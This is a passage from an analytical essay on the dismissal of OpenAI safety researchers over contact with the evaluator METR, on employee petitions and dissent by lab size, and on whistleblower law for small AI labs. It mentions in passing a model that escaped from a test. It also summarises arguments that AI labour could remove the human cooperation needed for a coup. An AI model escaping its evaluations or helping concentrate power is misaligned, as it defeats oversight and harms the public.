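OpenAI has not published the rules it says the researchers broke, or said what information it believes they mishandled. It isn't clear who decided to dismiss them or how many people took part in the decision. The letter mentions a rumour about a shared memo meant for the board, which the three say nobody had raised with them. The published replies came from the company's press office and the unnamed research leader, so outsiders can't tell what the three oversight bodies thought.

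The two sides disagree about whether the relevant policies already existed, which a dated document could settle. OpenAI refers to "established company procedures". The researchers say the investigation had no precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". If a written rule about contact with METR existed in August and Korbak broke it, the company's case is much stronger. If OpenAI wrote the rule afterwards, it punished him for something he could not have known was forbidden.

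An employer has decent reasons not to discuss former staff in public, including their privacy and the risk of revealing the secrets it is trying to protect. Neither reason prevents it from telling them in writing what they did wrong. Balesni invited OpenAI to do so and predicted that it would not.

It is also uncertain whether OpenAI was punishing dissent. None of the three has named a particular decision they were fired for opposing. Balesni says OpenAI punished them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests, which is a claim about OpenAI's motive. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing development until safety work catches up, but as far as anyone knows, OpenAI did not punish the other 393 employees who signed the petition.

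Wang wrote that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances. According to Woo and Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, when the company dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024, it also dismissed Pavel Izmailov, who had spent time on the safety team, for alleged leaks. In January 2026 it dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. The stated reason, according to Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026), was sexual discrimination against a colleague, an allegation Beiermeister calls "absolutely false".

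Some of the apparent pattern in these cases would be expected even at a company that never retaliated. Safety researchers handle sensitive results and talk to outsiders more than most employees do, so more of them will break rules about information. They are also more likely to have raised objections. A better test would be whether OpenAI also dismisses people who break the same rules but have never criticised it, such as a salesperson who uses disappearing messages with a customer. Only OpenAI has the records to make that comparison.

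### When talking to an evaluator is part of the job

Like the classification societies that Rush avoided at OceanGate, an outside evaluator employs people the company cannot dismiss. A warning in METR's report does not have to pass through OpenAI's managers. But METR gets most of its information from OpenAI's records and employees. OpenAI can end METR's access or dismiss an employee who answers its questions, so METR's independence depends partly on how safe those employees feel.

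Employees who talk to evaluators are in an awkward position because evaluators need the kind of information that a company wants to protect. An employee who explains how a model escaped from a test may have to describe how the test worked, and perhaps part of how the company built the model. The same explanation could be a necessary answer or a leak, depending on whether the employee had permission to give it. OpenAI both grants that permission and judges afterwards whether the employee exceeded it.

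Even a careful person will probably cross an unclear line eventually. Suppose that each message to an evaluator has a 0.5% chance of looking like a breach to someone who examines it later. After n messages, the chance of at least one apparent breach is

1 − 0.995^n.

This comes to 39% after 100 messages and 63% after 200. The figures are invented, and the messages aren't independent, since a single misunderstood rule could affect all of them or none. Still, a company that searches the messages of someone in Korbak's position has a good chance of finding a violation, whether or not it was looking for an excuse. Finding one is therefore weak evidence about why the company dismissed him.

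The same arithmetic gives employees a reason to say less. Halving the number of messages would cut the risk from 63% to 39%, but an evaluator would get half as many answers. This could happen even if the company doesn't want to frighten anyone.

OpenAI's policy on raising concerns may not help much here, because such policies protect people who report problems, and Korbak was answering questions. METR is a private non-profit, not a regulator, so conversations with it may also fall outside whistleblower law. An employee who accurately described a test without criticising anything could be less protected than one who filed a formal complaint about it.

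Clearer rules would remove much of the difficulty. Before an evaluation starts, a company could write down which subjects its staff may discuss, which messaging system they must use and who can approve exceptions. It could also keep the messages and give the evaluator a copy, so that neither side has to rely on memory. OpenAI would benefit too, because a dismissal for breaking a written rule is much easier to defend.

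In 2024, Achiam worried that product teams would shut safety staff out of sensitive meetings, a concern that also applies to this case. If the three researchers passed on model designs, they made his worry more reasonable and harmed colleagues who still have to win the product teams' trust. If they did not, OpenAI caused that harm by treating authorised contact as a leak.

The line is probably harder to draw in a larger organisation. At OpenAI's 2020 size of about 120 people, whoever ordered an investigation of Korbak would probably have known what his managers had asked him to do. In a company of several thousand, the people who investigate leaks may never have met him and have to rely on written rules, which at OpenAI were apparently still incomplete. However, knowing the objector's job does not guarantee fairness, as Lochridge's dismissal from OceanGate showed.

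### Has the affair frightened other employees?

The researchers' claim that colleagues are now afraid is plausible, since sudden dismissals without a clear explanation leave everyone else to guess what to avoid. But they made the claim about a week after losing access to the company, and they had an interest in showing that OpenAI had treated them badly. They may well have based it on what friends still working there told them, in which case it reflects the views of people who chose to contact them.

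There is little public evidence beyond the three researchers' own statements. Forlini describes a debate inside OpenAI about the firings, which suggests that at least some employees were still willing to argue. Wang wrote that the three were hearing about "vague rumors" told to staff to discredit them, so someone was still passing on news, though perhaps only in private. METR declined to comment to NPR, perhaps out of caution or confidentiality, or because it had nothing to add. Kokotajlo's complaint of a "chilling effect" dates from 2024, so it can't be a result of these dismissals.

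It would take many months of counting internal reports to detect whether the dismissals had made staff afraid to raise concerns. At the median rate in the NAVEX benchmark, a company of 5,000 would receive about 21 reports of all kinds in three months. If fear cut that by a quarter, the total would drop to 15 or 16, but a count of that size varies by four or five through chance alone. The drop would begin to stand out only after about nine months. Even then, few of the reports would concern AI safety, and some might be complaints about the dismissals themselves.

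An anonymous survey of the safety staff would be quicker, particularly if OpenAI had asked the same questions before October. METR could compare how freely employees answered its questions in August and afterwards. A future petition could be compared with July's, which had 394 signatures, and a shift towards anonymous signing would be a bad sign. Each comparison would be more useful with the same figures from another laboratory, because employees throughout the industry may have become more cautious as their companies prepared to go public.

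A fall in contact with outsiders would not by itself prove fear, either. If OpenAI published precise rules and its staff then sent evaluators fewer messages, they might only be following the rules. The survey would have to ask people whether they had withheld anything they thought an evaluator or a director should know.

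## Small AI labs: public objections per employee and legal protection

The AI researchers whose public objections are described so far worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, each of which now has thousands of staff. Smaller AI labs hardly appear in the record. Their employees may have less to object to or more to fear, but a small lab would produce few public objectors even if its staff were just as outspoken.

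### Why silence at a small lab proves little

If each employee of an AI lab had a 1% chance of objecting publicly to its decisions, a lab of 3,000 would have 30 objectors on average, but a lab of 30 would have only a 26% chance (1 − 0.99^30) of having even one. The last column of the table gives the highest rate of objecting at which the lab would still have a 5% chance of no objectors.

| Headcount | Expected objectors | Chance of at least one | Highest rate compatible with silence |
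|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.3 | 26% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 0.5 | 39% | 5.8% |
| 200 | 2 | 87% | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 30 | Almost 100% | 0.1% |

The staff of a lab of 30 with no public objections might therefore never object to anything, or they might be nine times as willing to object as the staff of the large lab. It is just as easy to overestimate dissent at a small lab. One public resignation from a lab of 30 is 3.3% of the headcount, which would make the lab look more than three times as rebellious as the large one.

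A fairer comparison would pool a hundred labs of 30 people each and count the objectors among all 3,000 employees. Even that count would probably be too low, because reporters may never hear of a resignation at an unknown start-up that they would have covered at OpenAI.

### Counting signatures on "Pacing the Frontier"

The petition *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The signatories wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing AI development alone, and that the technical and governance tools for a coordinated slowdown do not yet exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

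The public list of signatories shows their employers, even for those who signed anonymously. A copy saved that day by the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) contains 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives a total of 1,324 by 2 August.

Reliable headcounts are harder to find. On the evening of publication, Andrew Trask divided slightly later signature counts by each company's LinkedIn headcount. The first three rows of the table are his figures, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The headcounts in the other two rows come from the *Thinking Machines Lab* page on the job site Simplify and from Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026).

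| Employer | Signatures on 28 July | Headcount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google | 199 | 10,219 (DeepMind only) | 1.9% |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 6 | About 200 | 3% |
| Safe Superintelligence | 0 | Over 50 | 0% |

Some of these shares could be wrong by a factor of two or more. LinkedIn's totals can include contractors and people who have left without updating their profiles. Its figure for Anthropic is nearly three times the 2,000 or so that Olson reported early in the year, and new hiring probably explains only part of the difference. With 2,000 staff, Anthropic's share would be 27%.

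Google's share is probably too high, because Trask seems to have divided the number of signatories from the whole company by DeepMind's headcount alone. Dividing by Alphabet's 180,000 employees instead gives 0.1%. It would also help to know how many people the organisers approached at each company, and how many of its staff do research.

The results for small labs are even less certain. About the same share of staff signed at Thinking Machines Lab as at OpenAI, but with only six signatures, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 6%. If Safe Superintelligence's staff were as willing to sign as OpenAI's, a lab of 50 would still have had a 19% chance of no signatures. At Anthropic's rate, the chance would have been 0.6%. Safe Superintelligence's staff therefore seem to have been less willing to sign than Anthropic's, but may have been just as willing as OpenAI's. Its chief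 executive, Ilya Sutskever, signed within days, raising the share from zero to about 2%.

Nobody on the first day's list gave xAI as their employer, an absence that Mowshowitz calls conspicuous. If xAI had only 300 employees, and they were as willing to sign as Google's, the probability of no signatures would have been about 0.3%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The staff may have been afraid or uninterested, or the organisers may have known few people there.

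### Agreement with management

The signatories were asking the government to act, and their employers largely agreed with them, so most were not dissenting. Dario Amodei and four other co-founders of Anthropic signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, and both companies endorsed the statement. After the Hugging Face break-in, Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The high share at Anthropic could therefore reflect staff agreement with their chief executive rather than freedom to contradict him.

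An earlier letter was much closer to dissent. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reports that in February 2026, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees declared their support for Anthropic's refusal to let its AI be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous warfare. Google and OpenAI were both negotiating with the Pentagon at the time. The July statement drew about 520 signatures from the same two companies on its first day. The subjects were different and the February letter may not have circulated as widely, but the gap is what one would expect if people are more willing to sign when their managers approve.

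The July statement, which asked for preparations rather than an immediate slowdown, also drew signatories who disagreed with one another. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic signed although he believed the current pace was not yet dangerous. His colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called the industry's attempt to build machines smarter than people "insane and suicidal". A few signatories criticised their own employers in their comments. Swante Scholz, for example, worried that "my company is contributing to AI race dynamics" (quoted by akrolsmir).

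At least six of the people who signed by name had left their employers in public disputes by the end of October. Coxon, Liguori and Kirsch resigned, and OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni. A count of signatures does not distinguish them from an executive who signed with the company's approval.

Almost a quarter of the first day's signatories (267 people) were anonymous, as were all four current OpenAI employees who signed the 2024 right-to-warn letter. Some first-day signatories may have feared hostility from strangers more than from their managers. Anonymity protects people less in a small lab. The list includes one anonymous signature each from the start-ups Imbue and humans&, where a manager trying to identify the signatory would have far fewer people to suspect than at Google.

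### Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and xAI

Two former OpenAI executives who had complained about Altman in 2023 went on to run small labs. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab. There is little public evidence of how they treat employees who raise concerns about them.

Safe Superintelligence had hired over 50 people and raised $7 billion, or up to $140 million per employee, Globes reported in August 2026. In July it had no product and expected new investment from the chipmaker Nvidia to increase its computing power tenfold within a year, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). A few dozen people may soon oversee as much computing power as thousands do elsewhere. The company's best-known departure is co-founder Daniel Gross, who was chief executive until June 2025 and left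 to join Meta, The Decoder reported. No safety objection is on record.

Thinking Machines Lab has lost many more people. In January 2026, three members of its founding team, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, returned to OpenAI, and reports soon named at least two others who had left. According to *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026), Murati told staff she had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, wrote that Zoph had told Murati two days earlier that he was considering leaving, and that OpenAI did not share her concerns.

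Kahn and Goldman give several likely reasons for the January departures: much higher pay elsewhere, limited computing power and uncertainty about what the company would sell. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the lab's staff told them the main reason was money. None of the published accounts mentions a safety objection, so these departures don't count as safety dissent. The accusation against Zoph doesn't change this, since nobody has said publicly what he is accused of doing.

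Lilian Weng, another co-founder, left in late July, saying the role was affecting her health and she wanted a more focused job. Days later, The Information reported that she was rejoining OpenAI to work on self-improving AI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). Someone worried about the speed of AI development would be unlikely to choose that job. By November, a third of the lab's team had left, according to the Russian journalist Nikita Statsenko, although Simplify shows the headcount rising from about 140 in April to about 200 in July.

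Half of xAI's founding team had left by February 2026. One of them, Jimmy Ba, had led both research and safety, but there is no evidence that he objected to anything. Nolan (2026) reported in *X-odus* that his announcement thanked Elon Musk. At least six other researchers left within a few weeks. There is too little public information about xAI's earliest years, when it was small enough to compare with Safe Superintelligence, to show whether anyone raised safety concerns.

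Researchers who leave a lab without stating an objection may still have one, as Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos learned much later. They also have reason to leave politely, because the leading labs hire from the same small pool of people, as Axios notes. Anyone who publicly attacks one lab may worry about being hired by another. However, a researcher with several job offers can object with less risk than most employees.

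Neither Safe Superintelligence nor Thinking Machines Lab appears to have published a procedure for raising safety concerns, as Anthropic and OpenAI have. They may have private procedures or rely on staff talking to the founder. In most cases the law doesn't require them to do more.

### What the law requires of small labs

The European Union's 2019 whistleblowing directive sets thresholds by headcount, while the whistleblowing rules in California's law on advanced AI set them by computing power and revenue. A whistleblowing bill in the US Congress has no size threshold.

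| | EU Whistleblower Directive | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force, and covers breaches of the EU's AI Act from 2 August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | A bill, introduced in May 2025 |
| Threshold | 50 workers, for an internal reporting channel | More than 10^26 operations to train a model, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | None |
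| Whom it protects | Workers, including contractors and former staff | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and independent contractors |
| What a small lab may omit | The internal channel | The anonymous channel, or everything if it trains smaller models | Nothing |

Under the EU directive, an employer with 50 or more workers must set up a confidential internal channel, acknowledge each report within seven days and respond within three months. Smaller labs are usually exempt from these duties, but the ban on retaliation covers employers of every size, and staff can report directly to a public authority. National governments may also extend the duties to smaller employers whose work is risky enough.

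The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models depend mainly on how much computing power went into training, so a lab of 49 people could have to follow them without having to give its staff an internal way to report a breach. The directive also protects only reports about breaches of EU law, so it offers little help to an engineer who thinks a legal experiment is reckless. Having more than 50 employees doesn't by itself bring Safe Superintelligence under the directive, because its offices are in California and Israel.

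SB 53 goes further in one respect by protecting some warnings about lawful conduct. An employee may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The report can go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. The law does not list private evaluators such as METR as recipients.

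Every developer above the computing threshold must tell the relevant employees about their rights and must not retaliate. Only those with over $500 million in revenue, counting companies under common control, must also provide an anonymous reporting channel. They must send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report and inform their directors every quarter.

Safe Superintelligence has no product and therefore no sales, so it could spend billions of dollars on training without having to provide the anonymous channel. Thinking Machines Lab released its only product of 2025 in October, as a limited test version, and was presumably well below the revenue threshold too. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, whose revenue almost certainly puts xAI above the threshold.

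SB 53's definition of a protected employee could be a bigger problem in a small lab than the revenue threshold. It covers people whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, might not have qualified. A lab of 30 may have nobody with that responsibility, just as OceanGate had no director of safety even though its manual listed one. California's general whistleblower law still protects employees of any company who report illegal conduct, but not those who report a danger that breaks no law.

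The federal bill would close most of these gaps. As introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley, it would protect workers at employers of any size who report a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. Workers could complain to the Department of Labor and later sue, and employers could not use arbitration agreements to keep cases out of court. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

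### Should small labs be exempt?

Complying with rules usually costs a small company more per employee. A full-time compliance officer would make up 3.3% of the staff at a lab of 30 but only 0.03% at a lab of 3,000. A formal channel for complaints may also achieve less in a lab where everyone can talk to the founder and recognise one another's writing. Judging by the 2020 workplace survey, a written policy may do little by itself to prevent retaliation. A founder who has to treat every complaint as a legal matter might become harder to talk to.

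These are good reasons not to make a ten-person start-up copy Google's procedures, but they don't justify exempting it from every requirement. A ban on retaliation places very little burden on an employer that doesn't intend to retaliate. A small lab could pay an outside lawyer to receive reports, or share the service with others, as the EU directive allows companies with 50 to 249 workers to do. An outsider would also help keep employees anonymous by passing on the substance of a complaint without the employee's wording.

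The danger from a lab also depends more on what it builds than on how many people work there. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California AI bill in 2024, he argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The same argument applies to a threshold based on revenue. Safe Superintelligence could easily afford an outside reporting service. Rush's control of OceanGate shows why staff need more than access to the founder when the founder's own decision worries them.

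The case for an exemption is much stronger for a company that adapts another company's model to sort invoices. A sensible rule might require any lab that trains models above a certain level of computing power or dangerous capability to have an outside channel for complaints, and apply only the ban on retaliation to other small firms. The people receiving the complaints would still need to be competent, as the handling of Lochridge's complaint about Titan shows.

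### When AI does the work of potential objectors

Headcount may become an even worse guide to a lab's importance as AI does more of the work. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the main stage of model training at Anthropic, wrote when signing the July statement that "every month, more work is done by the models themselves", including the design and analysis of experiments. His colleague Alex Cloud reported no longer writing code (both quoted by akrolsmir). Willison says 80% of Anthropic's code is produced with its own AI tool.

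In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that anyone trying to seize power has always needed the cooperation of many people, some of whom could refuse, and that AI able to do their work would remove that need. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly that institutions serve human interests partly because they depend on human labour, and may stop doing so as that dependence fades. Both are arguments about the future rather than measurements of what has happened in laboratories.

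If each employee has a 1% chance of objecting publicly, the expected number of objectors in a lab of 3,000 people is 30. If the lab replaces nine tenths of its staff with AI and keeps the same output, that number drops to three, with a 95% chance of at least one. If it shrinks to 30 people, that chance falls to 26%. There would also be fewer people to notice a problem, and each would see less of the work directly.

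A threat to resign might carry more weight in such a lab, at least for a while, because each remaining person could be very hard to replace. That advantage would disappear if AI could soon do that person's job too. Mowshowitz expects employees of AI labs to lose their leverage over time and urges them to organise while they have it.

So far the leading labs have grown as their AI has improved. OpenAI had about 120 employees in 2020 and, by LinkedIn's count, more than 10,000 in July 2026, so it has far more potential objectors. The concern is that this growth may reverse, or that new labs may never need to hire thousands of people.

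A company could also train its AI systems to flag dangerous instructions or refuse to carry them out. The systems might catch faults that a tired engineer would miss, and they would not risk losing a salary by objecting. However, the company would decide what they flagged and who received the warnings, and it could retrain them if the warnings became inconvenient. An outside evaluator could test whether the systems still gave warnings, but would need access to the versions the company used internally as well as those it sold.
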